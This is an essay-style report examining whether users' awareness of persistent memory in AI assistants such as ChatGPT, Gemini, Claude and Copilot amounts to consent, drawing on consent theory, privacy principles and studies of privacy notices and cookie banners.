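# Does user awareness suffice to legitimize persistent memory in AI assistants?

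## How AI assistants remember people between conversations

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps after a conversation ends and reuses in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all have some form of it. Memory spares people from repeating themselves, but a remark made for one purpose can also shape answers on different subjects weeks later.

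Companies tend to respond to worries about memory by pointing to the user's knowledge and choice. Google announced in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* that memory would be on by default for British users, adding that "you remain in control" and can turn the setting off at any time. Whether knowing about memory and being able to turn it off makes the practice acceptable depends partly on what these systems do with what people tell them.

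Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write an email explaining two absences to her manager, and mentions in passing that she has a bowel disease. Weeks later, she asks the same assistant which of two jobs to apply for, then asks for help with a shopping list and a message to her landlord about a broken toilet. She doesn't mention the disease again, but the assistant uses it in all three answers. It recommends the job that lets her work from home, fills the list with foods that are easy to digest, and drafts a message telling the landlord that her condition makes the repair urgent.

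### What happens to one remark

A language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, does not retain anything between conversations on its own. Its parameters, the internal numbers set during training, do not change when people chat with it. The model produces each reply by continuing a text made up of the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, which the surrounding software supplies again at every turn. A new conversation starts with a new text, which contains nothing from earlier conversations unless something adds it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude without memory as "stateless", an engineering term for a system that carries nothing over from one use to the next.

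Memory software brings a user's earlier remarks into new conversations. When the woman types the sentence about her illness, the service saves the conversation in her chat history, as it would without any memory feature. The memory system then picks out what seems worth keeping. Claude now writes entries under topic headings during the chat; its older memory system summarised conversations and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT's current system continually updates a broad summary of the user, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, though some users can switch back to an older system that keeps an explicit list. An entry in such a list might read "has a bowel disease, sometimes misses work". This leaves out that she mentioned the disease to only one person, and only to explain two absences.

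When she asks about jobs, the software has to fetch the entry. The simplest way is to add the whole summary to every new conversation, as Claude's older memory did. The other way is to search the stored text. Claude's chat search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the request. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer. A question about jobs could well retrieve the mention of the disease, since the original conversation was about work.

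Finally, the system adds the retrieved words to the model's input, where the model can use them like any other text. This is how the woman's disease gets into a message to a landlord. Unless the developer adds a rule, nothing in these steps limits a fact to the purpose for which she shared it. In ChatGPT, the fact may also affect web searches, because OpenAI allows memory to shape their wording. OpenAI gives the example of a dietary preference that refines a search for restaurants.

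### Saved entries, past chats and training data

Saved memory is a separate store of short entries about the user, often shown on a settings page. Chat-history recall draws on past conversations, directly or through summaries, without listing an entry for each fact. The difference matters if the woman wants to find out where the assistant got its information. If the disease is a saved memory, she can read the entry and delete it. If the assistant recalled it from her history, the source is an old chat about an email, and the details drawn from that chat can change as the system updates what it treats as useful. OpenAI stores the two separately, so deleting the email chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it.

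Entries also differ in who starts them. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples of entries that users request, such as telling Gemini to remember that they do not own a car. Other entries are assistant-initiated, meaning that the system saves them without the user asking. Claude saves such entries, as does ChatGPT where that behaviour is available. The woman's entry was assistant-initiated, since she asked for an email and the assistant also saved a record. OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about who starts an entry. *Memory in ChatGPT* covers both kinds, while *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories only as details the user has "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Someone who had read only the second page would reasonably believe that ChatGPT adds nothing to the list unless she asks.

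Memory is different from training on user data, though people easily confuse them. Memory adds text to one person's conversations without changing the model, whereas training uses many people's conversations to change the parameters of the model everyone uses. A user can want either without the other, and Microsoft told users of its older Copilot app that they could refuse training and keep personalisation. But memory and training can draw on the same material. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on.

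Google long tied chat history to AI training. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), as it stood in October, one setting called Keep activity both saved a user's chats and allowed Google to train on them, so a person who wanted a chat history had to accept training too. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 17 November that Google was separating the two over the following weeks.

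### Defaults and switches in late 2026

The table covers personal accounts. Its main sources are the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pages already named and Microsoft's privacy page for the Copilot app it released on 18 August 2026.

| Assistant | What it can draw on | Memory at the start | Main switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats and custom instructions; on some plans also files and connected apps such as Gmail | Not stated in OpenAI's memory help page | Memory as a whole; on some accounts, separate switches for saved memories and chat history; temporary chat |
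| Gemini | Instructions the user has saved, insights from past chats, connected apps | On, in the launches of August 2025 and (for the UK) April 2026 | Memory; chat history; connected apps; temporary chat |
| Claude | Entries by topic, saved during chats; on paid plans, a search of past chats | On, but off for sensitive topics | Memory, with a choice to pause or reset; sensitive topics; chat search; incognito chat |
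| Copilot | Saved memories and chat history; activity in Bing, Edge and MSN | Not stated for the new app | Saved memories; shared experience with other Microsoft products; personalised advertising |

*Enable or Disable Copilot Personalization and Memory*, a guide on a Windows users' forum, lists memory as on by default in Copilot's older app and is the best evidence on that default. Defaults for work accounts vary. Microsoft tells administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot that they don't need to do anything to turn memory on, whereas Anthropic leaves it off for organisations until an owner enables it.

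Google turns on memory of past chats by default, but before Gemini personalises its answers from Gmail, Photos, Search or YouTube, it shows a card on which the user can connect every app, choose some or decline. The November change may complicate this. McNeal writes that Google now turns both chat history and training off by default, while an earlier Google help page had Keep activity on for adults. It is unclear whether the new default applies to existing accounts. Gemini's memory relies on saved chats, so a new user with history off might have memory on but very little in it. Google will also keep chats for about two months when history is off, compared with 72 hours in the October notice.

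"Off" does not mean the same thing from one product to the next:

- In Claude, pausing keeps the existing entries but stops their use, and conversations held during the pause stay out of memory afterwards. Resetting deletes everything.
- In ChatGPT, turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and if the user turns it on again the system may build new memories from them. OpenAI also keeps a limited use of context for rare, high-risk safety situations, whatever the setting.
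- In the new Copilot app, turning off saved memories does not delete those already saved. In the old app the equivalent switch made Copilot forget them.

Companies also move these switches to different menus. Anthropic has put the chat search switch under "Capabilities", then under "Memory" and, in the newest layout it describes, under "Your Claude". In April, Google told British users that the memory setting was under "Personal context". By November, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) was directing readers to "Personal Intelligence" for a new page that groups what Gemini remembers under headings such as work and relationships, and lets the user edit it. According to Google's support page, the feature was only for paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account elsewhere. This report later discusses audits of how well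 such pages match what the systems store.

Whether an assistant would remember the woman's disease depends on the product. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise answers when memory is on, and *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) lists health among the subjects that the new summary covers. OpenAI likewise warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. By default, Claude's memory stores nothing about health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar matters. The first time it leaves out such information, Claude shows a notice that lets the user allow these entries. Microsoft said that the older Copilot did not remember demographic or other sensitive data. So the example fits ChatGPT or Gemini with memory on, and Claude only if the woman has opted in. But Claude's sensitive-topics setting governs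 only what goes into memory. The email chat stays in her history, and on a paid plan a search of past chats could presumably still find it.

Most of these memory features are less than three years old. OpenAI gave memory to ChatGPT Plus subscribers in April 2024, and Google let paying Gemini users save facts about themselves that November (techyes, *Google gemini chatbot memory*, 2024). On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations as well as saved entries (OpenAI community forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations*, 2025). Gemini followed in August 2025 with a version that was on by default, according to Chrome Unboxed, and in February 2026 9to5Google (2026) reported that recall of past chats was reaching free users outside Europe. Claude's memory reached free and paying users in March, according to Syracuse University, and Gemini's began rolling out in Britain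 on 29 April, according to PPC Land. Microsoft (2025) gave mid-September 2026 as the general release date for chat-history recall in Copilot at work, after a preview that began in November 2025.

### What users gain

The most obvious benefit of memory is that a person can resume a long project without explaining it again. Assistants can also apply small preferences across chats. In Ellis's example, a vegetarian who asks Gemini for recipes gets none with meat. Anthropic describes a user who asks Claude for an update to her manager without having to say who the manager is or how that person likes updates written. Google also describes suggestions the user might not have thought to ask for, such as books or stops on a trip that suit her past choices. These descriptions come mostly from the companies selling the assistants, and they do not measure how much time or trouble memory saves. They are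 still believable, because a model that reads relevant facts about a person can fit its answer to her.

Memory may help most with the facts that cause the most concern. People with a chronic illness have to explain it over and over, and Anthropic offers its sensitive-topics setting to those who would rather not keep repeating it. The woman might be glad of a shopping list that avoids foods she cannot eat. She might also be glad that the assistant considered working from home when it compared the jobs, or she might have preferred to judge them without taking her illness into account. The message to the landlord is harder to welcome because it would tell another person something she had told only her manager, though she can still delete the sentence before sending it.

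### Notice, awareness, consent, control and legitimacy

This report distinguishes five concepts that the companies' defence conflates. Notice is what a company tells users about its practice. Awareness is what users actually know about the practice, whether or not they agree to it. Consent is permission that users give intentionally, with enough understanding and without being controlled by others. Control is a user's practical ability to see, limit, correct, delete or switch off memory. A practice is legitimate if it is morally permissible towards the user and others affected, whether or not it is lawful.

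Any of these can be present without the next. OpenAI may publish a clear help page that the woman never opens. If she hears about memory from a friend, dislikes it and leaves it on because she cannot find the switch, she is aware of it but has hardly consented. Google's documents show how easily a default can be mistaken for permission. Its privacy notice lists Memory among the features for which Google relies on the user's consent under EU and UK data protection law, but according to its British announcement, the setting is on by default. A default records no act by the user, so the two documents are consistent only if Google asks for permission at some other point.

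## What awareness would have to do to make memory legitimate

Google's assurance to British users, "you remain in control", relies on a familiar idea: permission can make acceptable what would otherwise be a wrong. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to the operation. The defence of memory applies this idea to personal information, and it has three premises:

1. An adult can permit others to do things that mainly affect her, and her permission makes them acceptable.
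2. An assistant's memory of a user mainly affects that user.
3. A user who knows about the memory, could turn it off and keeps using the assistant has permitted it.

If all three claims are true, the memory is legitimate. The claim that knowing use amounts to permission is the most doubtful, but the other two also have limits.

### How far an adult's permission reaches

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic defence of letting adults decide what mainly concerns themselves. Mill imagines a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and he has heard the warning, Mill thinks he should be free to cross, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill also allows the law to require warning labels on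 poisons, because no buyer could want to be ignorant of what the bottle contains. In both cases, a person's awareness of the danger is most of what justifies leaving the choice to them.

Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think clearly. He also denies that a person can validly sell himself into slavery. Voluntary choices deserve respect partly because they are evidence that people find what they chose at least bearable. A slave's staying isn't evidence of this, because he cannot leave. Remembering someone's diet is nothing like enslaving him, but the same reasoning applies to a small extent. Unless a user could change her mind about memory, her continued use doesn't suggest that she accepts it.

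Mill is mainly concerned with when society may interfere with a person's choices. Defending memory also requires showing that the company does not wrong the user. Bystanders may have no right to stop a man from crossing a rickety bridge, but the owner who charges him a toll may still be at fault. The man's informed permission could clear the owner of fault. A user's informed permission could clear the company in the same way, if she has really given it.

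Many memory entries concern only the user, such as a preference for short emails. Others involve people who never agreed to be remembered, such as the manager and landlord whom the woman with the bowel disease mentions in her chats, and she cannot agree for them.

### Knowing without agreeing, and agreeing without knowing

Suppose an employer requires its staff to use an assistant with memory switched on. One employee reads every help page and could explain the system to her colleagues. She is fully aware of the memory but has not consented to it, because nobody gave her a choice.

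Consent can also remain valid when the person is no longer aware of it. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, describes a party whose host announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to have their credit card charged for cleaning. A guest hears this, becomes absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the host may charge the card, even though the guest had lost track of the time. Similarly, a man might study Claude's settings in March, decide to let it remember his diabetes, and forget the decision by June. He is surprised when Claude then brings up his diabetes, but his permission still stands, though he did need to know in March what he was agreeing to.

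The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp worked out what such agreement involves. According to *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on the subject, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others. Beauchamp kept to this definition in *Informed Consent* (2011). It was written for medicine and research, but its parts are general enough to apply to memory, and awareness supplies rather little of it:

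| Condition | What awareness can supply |
|---|---|
| Substantial understanding | Part of it. Knowing that ChatGPT remembers things is less than knowing that a remark about an illness may turn up in a message to a landlord. |
| Substantial absence of control by others | None of it. The employee knows that she has no choice, and knowing it does not give her one. |
| Intention | A precondition. Nobody can intend to permit something she has never heard of, but a person who has heard of it may intend only to get an email written. |
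| Authorisation | None of it. Authorising is something a person does, and she can know all about a practice without doing it. |

Authorisation is the least obvious of these. Jon Waltz and T. W. Scheuneman defined informed consent as "awareness and assent" without duress, which is close to the companies' defence. Faden and Beauchamp object that a patient can go along with a doctor's orders the way a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child knows what is coming and complies, but gives no permission. A person authorises something only if she uses her own authority to give someone else the right to act, accepts some responsibility for the result, and understands that she is doing both.

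They also distinguish this kind of consent from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, 19-year-old Carol carefully decides to give a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation in the moral sense, but her consent is legally void. Conversely, a user who clicks "I agree" without reading may satisfy a rule without authorising anything. A company's compliance with the required procedure is therefore weak evidence that its users gave permission.

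### When carrying on counts as agreement

When memory is on by default, most users never click anything about it, so the defence has to treat their continued use as consent. The political philosopher A. John Simmons asked in 1976 when silence can count as consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* retells his example of a company chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only if people know that the situation calls for their consent, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know when that period ends. He also thinks objecting must be fairly easy and must not have severe consequences for them.

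Memory does well on two of Simmons's conditions, since refusing it is easy and has mild consequences. David Hume, in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, compared a poor peasant who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's rule only by leaping into the ocean. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, can turn off memory and keep the rest of the product. Memory that is on by default does badly on Simmons's other conditions. The woman was thinking about her email when the system saved a note about her illness, and nobody asked her then whether she objected. Claude comes closer to the boardroom example when it leaves out a sensitive fact for the first time and shows a notice about allowing such entries.

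Puryear would require less for consent than Simmons. Outside a port terminal in Barbados, he read a sign stating that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to screening or inspection. He went in to reach the streets of Bridgetown, not to agree to a search. Yet he thinks he plainly did agree, because he chose to do what he knew would count as agreeing. Puryear adds that consent does not always require actual knowledge. A diner who orders a meal without realising that restaurants charge for food still has to pay if he should have known.

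The Barbados case is the best support for the claim that knowing use counts as permission. Puryear uses it to defend the theory that people consent to a government by living under it. He admits that most political philosophers reject this theory, but one can accept the case without accepting the theory. The case suggests that awareness plus continued use can be enough when the notice is prominent, the user sees it before the practice begins, and refusing is easy.

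However, Puryear also says that without the sign he would have had a valid complaint, because nobody could have expected him to know. A help page that few people open is more like a notice in the harbourmaster's office than a sign at the door. The sign also described what would happen, and a traveller who agrees to a bag search has not agreed to let the port record his medicines and tell his hotel about them.

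Simmons distinguishes the attitude of approval from the act of consenting. A board member may dislike a plan but agree to it because she is embarrassed to object alone, and someone who would have liked the plan may never have had the chance to agree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which uses people's preferences to teach assistants when to draw on memories, warns against treating a predicted preference as consent to collect, keep or disclose information. Even a survey finding that nearly everyone enjoyed being remembered would not show that they had consented to it.

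### The steps from being told to being able to reconsider

For continued use to carry the moral weight of permission, seven things have to go right:

1. The company tells the user about the memory.
2. She notices what it tells her.
3. She understands it well enough to foresee the main consequences.
4. She can refuse at a cost she can bear.
5. The company carries out her refusal.
6. It uses the information only in ways she agreed to.
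7. She remains able to reconsider.

Awareness covers being told, noticing and understanding, but a user may understand without being told. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician undergoing an operation may need no explanation. Similarly, an engineer who builds memory systems can understand Gemini's without Google's help. But a company with millions of customers cannot assume that they all have such expertise. It also matters whether users are aware at the time information is stored. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) notes that company documents often present stored information as something the user asked to have stored, whereas audits suggest that the systems gather most entries in the background without the user's awareness.

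The company largely controls what happens after that, including whether the assistant meets the requirement to stay within what the user agreed to. Consent can be broad or narrow. A patient may authorise a doctor to make all her decisions, and a user could likewise let an assistant use anything she types for any purpose. Many people want something narrower. The interviews in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, revealed two kinds of limit that an on/off switch cannot express: standing agreements that the companion would ask before raising a subject, and material that it was not to use even silently.

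Being able to reconsider also requires more than having the final say on each answer. The woman can delete the sentence about her illness before she sends the message to her landlord, but the memory entry will still be there for the next message. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that, with assistants that act for people, choosing whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give someone control over the action the AI carries out. The study therefore examines whether users can revise a direction they gave earlier.

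A failure at any of these steps weakens the permission, though often only in part. If the woman expected the assistant to use her illness only in advice about work, her permission covers the comparison of jobs but not the message to the landlord. If she turns memory off and the company keeps using the entry, it has no permission from that day on, however well she understood the product beforehand. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls permission that is present but doubtful "murky consent".

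### What the 1973 principles asked for

Much of this list is older than AI assistants. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare studied the effects of keeping computer records about people. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed five principles that later shaped privacy rules in the United States and Europe.

| Principle | What it would mean for an assistant's memory |
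|---|---|
| No record system may be secret. | The user can learn that memory exists. |
| People can find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it. | She can see the entry about her illness and where the assistant has used it. |
| People can prevent the use of information for a new purpose without their consent. | She can stop a remark made for one email from reaching her landlord. |
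| People can correct or amend a record. | She can fix an entry that names the wrong disease. |
| Organisations must make sure that data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse. | The company has duties that do not depend on her noticing anything. |

The committee saw nothing inherently unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, provided both sides helped set the terms, an arrangement it called "mutuality". A person who wants to deal with an organisation has to share control over the record, and the organisation should not decide alone what goes into it or how to use it. The committee observed that organisations commonly behaved as if they could decide alone. It wanted a law with criminal penalties and a right to sue for damages.

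In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, recommended four less demanding principles for commercial websites: notice, choice, access and security. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that this version dropped the earlier committee's concern with purpose and reliability and concentrated on procedure. In practice, a business could do as it liked with people's information if it told them and they chose to proceed. The companies' defence of memory follows the same pattern.

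The ethics statement of *PERSIST* (2026), a memory system for spoken conversation, calls for making collection visible, allowing inspection and deletion, and keeping each record to the right user and application. Restricting a record to one application would limit where it can be used, but it would not have helped the woman, because her email, job search and message to the landlord all happened in the same application.

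### Susser's case for notice without consent

Susser, a philosopher of technology, accepts that notice-and-consent has failed as privacy regulation but argues that notice is still worth keeping. He begins with five criticisms from other scholars.

The choice is usually all or nothing, and refusing can mean giving up too much. Susser's example is a grandparent who must accept a social network's terms or stop seeing pictures of the grandchildren. This is less of a problem when users can turn off an assistant's memory separately, but it still applies fully to anyone who needs the memory and objects to one of the ways the company uses it, such as a person who would otherwise have to explain a chronic illness repeatedly.

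The next criticism is that people are poorly equipped to understand privacy notices or weigh distant risks, while companies know exactly what they stand to gain. Memory may widen this gap. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) observes that an AI system can hold far richer records of a consumer's past than people can recall. It hypothesizes that this imbalance makes people feel more vulnerable and less autonomous, and that the effect shrinks when companies make memory visible and let users control how long it lasts, but it leaves these claims to be tested.

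Critics also argue that nobody can keep up with all the organisations that handle their data, especially as the arrangements between them keep changing. One assistant is easier to keep track of than hundreds of websites, but connecting it to email and other apps makes this harder.

The criticism most relevant to memory is about aggregation, the combining of harmless facts into revealing ones. A person deciding whether to mention something cannot know what a company will later combine it with. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples in which the user discloses nothing sensitive. An assistant may have learned something about a user's health when the user turns down its suggestion to go for a run, and it can infer that a user has poor eyesight if it often has to read messages aloud. Memory creates more chances for such inferences because it carries facts from one conversation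 to another, and a user who reads every saved entry may still not foresee them.

Finally, privacy protects individual goods and also social ones, such as the norms that let people speak freely to a doctor or a friend. Individuals should not have to decide whether to preserve those social goods each time they click to give consent.

Susser reduces the five to three complaints: notice-and-consent offers no real choices, it offers choices that people are ill-equipped to make, and it asks them to make choices that should not be theirs. All three concern what consent is supposed to do. People who consent usually waive some rights and take on responsibility for what follows, so they need to understand the decision deeply. A notice that doesn't give them that understanding can still teach them something useful.

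It can give them what Susser calls "situational awareness", a basic grasp of who is collecting information about them, when and why. A person who learns that her cloud storage service sends files to other companies may become suspicious and ask why. She might also withhold certain facts, use privacy software, give the system misleading information, or realise that she has a legal right to assert. For the woman with the bowel disease, knowing that the assistant keeps what she types might be enough to make her write "two absences for medical reasons" and leave out the disease.

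Notices can also help people who never read them. Campaigners and regulators can study them on everyone's behalf, and companies may improve their conduct while writing them. Susser cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who found that many American banks and other financial institutions first learned how data moved through their own organisations when a 1999 law made them describe it to customers. Many then decided to change some of their practices.

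This rests on a modest idea of autonomy, which Susser takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz describes an autonomous person as "a (part) author of his own life". Upbringing and circumstances determine some of a person's life, but people can still shape it through successive decisions if they have adequate options and are free of coercion and manipulation. They have to know what their options are, but not everything about them. On this view, telling a user about memory respects her even when the information is incomplete, because it lets her make more of her own decisions.

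Susser imagines notice working on top of laws that already forbid plainly harmful uses of data, and he does not conclude that notice makes a practice legitimate. He warns that some people assume a company protects their privacy just because it has a privacy policy, and that powerful companies could use a revival of notice as moral cover.

His argument leaves the companies room to reply. The demand for deep understanding comes from medicine, where a patient can lose a kidney, and it seems excessive for an assistant that remembers someone's preference for vegetarian recipes. Even Faden and Beauchamp accept that doctors may decide many routine, low-risk matters without asking. The required understanding can reasonably rise with the stakes, so that a short notice and a working switch are enough for the recipes. But the same switch often controls memory of both the recipes and the user's bowel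 disease, and low-stakes facts can become high-stakes when combined.

### Respect for choice and the objection to paternalism

The best case for treating awareness as sufficient comes from people who want to be remembered. The woman might have read about memory, know that it may bring up her illness at awkward moments, and prefer that to explaining her diet every week. Rejecting her consent because most users do not understand these systems would be judging her by other people's ignorance. If regulators removed the feature for her own good, they would be treating her as a child.

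Philosophers call this paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because one believes it will promote her good. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) describes two liberal arguments against it. The practical argument is that a society that permits paternalism will probably end up worse off over time than one that rejects it completely. The other is that people have a right of autonomy, which paternalism would violate even when it made them better off. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds arguments of both kinds in Mill. He thinks the practical argument creates only a presumption against interference, and that even the argument from the value of free choice permits some interference.

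Many protections for users are not paternalistic. If a company must ask before it stores a health condition, the user can still say yes. If it must honour her deletions, the rule enforces her choice. A default also does not become a user's choice just because she can reverse it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that any arrangement of options makes some of them more likely, so a company cannot avoid influencing the decision. When Google turns memory on by default, more users have it than if they had to ask for it, and respect for choice does not obviously favour that arrangement.

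Soft paternalism allows somewhat more. It permits interference only to check that a person is acting voluntarily and knows what she is doing, or when either condition is not met. An assistant could therefore show a warning when someone first mentions an illness, or wait briefly before storing the information. Once she has made an informed choice, the soft paternalist leaves her alone.

Rules that bind only the company are harder to classify, but they can still be paternalistic towards users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a ban on making cigarettes as "impure" paternalism, because it restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. A ban on memory would be paternalistic in the same way towards users who had really consented to it. There may be other reasons for such rules; according to teaching notes from Pomona College, members of a society may simply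 not want to help enforce wicked contracts. That reason could support a ban on outrageous uses of memory, but hardly a ban on ordinary ones such as remembering a shopping list.

Mill treats sellers differently from buyers. He thought the state should generally leave people free to drink, but he called the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil", which justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. The parallel applies to an AI company only if it profits from influence that is bad for the user, which is an empirical question. If it does, the user's knowledge that memory exists is no reason to leave that incentive unchecked.

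A duty to act in the user's interests raises the same worry about autonomy. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should be fiduciaries, bound like a lawyer or a trustee to put the client's interests first. It concedes that such an agent might sometimes go against what the user says she wants, and responds that a fiduciary should advise people without acting as a moral authority over them. An assistant built this way could ask the woman whether she wants her landlord to know about her illness, and then write the message as she wishes.

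The objection to paternalism is a convincing argument against banning memory for adults who understand it and want it. It gives much less support to a company that counts people as willing when they left memory on only because they never found the setting to turn it off.

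## Evidence that privacy notices and consent prompts fail

Most evidence about whether people read, understand and act on privacy notices comes from websites, which have asked for permission to use personal data for much longer than AI assistants have. The results are mostly discouraging, but some of the failures have more to do with websites than with notices in general.

### The cost of reading

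In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website she visited, once a year. They measured the policies of the 75 most popular sites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is typical of people with a high-school education. To estimate the number of sites, they took the audience-research firm Nielsen's monthly counts of the websites people visited at home and at work, multiplied them by twelve, and subtracted between a quarter and a third because people return to many of the same sites.

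| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a policy | 2,071 | 2,514 | 3,112 |
| Minutes to read it | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Websites visited in a year | 1,354 | 1,462 | 1,518 |
| Hours a year to read every policy | 181 | 244 | 304 |
| Hours a year to skim every policy for one fact | 81 | 154 | 293 |

The skimming figures come from an online test in which people had to find a company's street address in its policy. The best estimate for full reading, 244 hours a year, comes to 40 minutes a day, at a time when Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its table and arithmetic give 244.) McDonald and Cranor valued the time at $781 billion a year nationwide, compared with $21 billion for all American online advertising in 2007.

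The number of websites is the least certain input. Nielsen did not count visits over a whole year, so McDonald and Cranor assumed that people revisit sites from month to month at about the same rate as from week to week. The total would be lower if many sites shared a policy, and perhaps twice as high if people compared the policies of rival sites before choosing one, as the Federal Trade Commission had hoped.

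In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read the policies they agree to. They asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. At normal reading speed, its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read and its terms of service about a quarter of an hour. Three-quarters of participants used a "quick join" button to skip the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, and 98% missed clauses that allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

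This was an artificial task. According to the International Business Times, participants thought they were evaluating a new site before its launch, so they had little reason to study its terms. But people seem to read no more when they are shopping for themselves. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) describes a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen that followed the browsing of more than 90,000 American households. Only one or two in a thousand people shopping for software opened a licence agreement. Licence agreements are similar to privacy policies, though not the same.

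Skipping a policy can also be sensible. Economists use the term "rational inattention" for ignoring information that one expects to be worth less than the effort of getting it. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* cites several studies that use this idea to explain why people don't read policies. Tkacik (2017) reported in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* that Cranor, who studies privacy policies, doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them herself.

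Even when skipping a privacy policy is rational, the user still doesn't know what it contains, so rational inattention doesn't help the company's case. The decision to skip it also rests on a guess about the risks, which may be wrong. In a small pilot study, McDonald and Cranor found that some people thought their only serious risk online was losing up to $50 to credit card fraud. People who don't read the policy are more likely to expect ordinary terms, or legal protection from the worst ones, than to be indifferent to privacy, as some companies argue they are. Someone who joins NameDrop with those expectations has not agreed to its clause about giving up a child.

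### Whether simpler notices help

In a survey experiment reported in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016), none of the techniques for simplifying a privacy disclosure made respondents better informed or changed their behaviour. The experiment tested formats that lawmakers and consumer groups recommend, as well as warning boxes that listed only the practices people would least expect. It measured what respondents understood and how willing they were to reveal personal information. The results suggest that length and jargon are not the main reason privacy notices fail.

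Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, so he had a stake in the result. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, he and Chilton feared readers would distrust findings that matched the researchers' expectations, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. This makes it less likely that they chose their measures to suit the outcome.

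Respondents' indifference to what the notice said could explain why their behaviour stayed the same, but not why they learned nothing. They may not have concentrated on the notice, since people filling in a survey have little reason to, however clear it is. The experiment may therefore show that simple wording cannot make people pay attention, while leaving open whether it helps those who already do. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran six online experiments on contract terms for the British government, cites earlier research suggesting that better presentation can improve comprehension. The next section covers notices that worked.

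Ben-Shahar (2017) went further, testifying to the US Congress that simplified disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies that collect their data. A survey of consumers can't establish the claim about companies, and there is evidence against that claim, since some American banks changed their practices after a law required them to describe those practices to customers.

*Senseful Consense* (2026), an attempt to write cookie banners in plain language, still finds a significant gap between the transparency the law requires and what users understand.

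### What a click on a cookie banner shows

Responding to a cookie banner takes much less effort than reading a privacy policy. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that advertisers can track that person across sites. European law requires websites to get consent before setting cookies that are not strictly necessary, and many websites request it in a box with one or two buttons.

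Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banner on a German e-commerce site over about four months and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. In one experiment, some visitors saw a list of cookie categories or companies with every box already ticked, while others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty. Around 30% of visitors on phones and tablets and 10% on computers accepted everything when the boxes started ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when they started empty. The researchers compared this with records from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites. Among people who made a choice on those sites, 98.8% accepted all cookies if the boxes started ticked and 5.6% if they started empty.

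A banner in the bottom left corner drew a response from 37% of visitors, but a thin bar across the top drew one from only 3%. A link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

Most of these visitors had little at stake. About 85% of the site's users normally left within ten seconds, and many had come only to look up a product. People who don't care either way will leave the boxes as they find them, which would produce these same results. So the experiment is strong evidence that acceptance doesn't amount to agreement, though only weak evidence that people object to tracking. The software showed the different banners in rotation, so each group presumably held much the same views, yet whether people "accepted" depended on which boxes the site had ticked for them.

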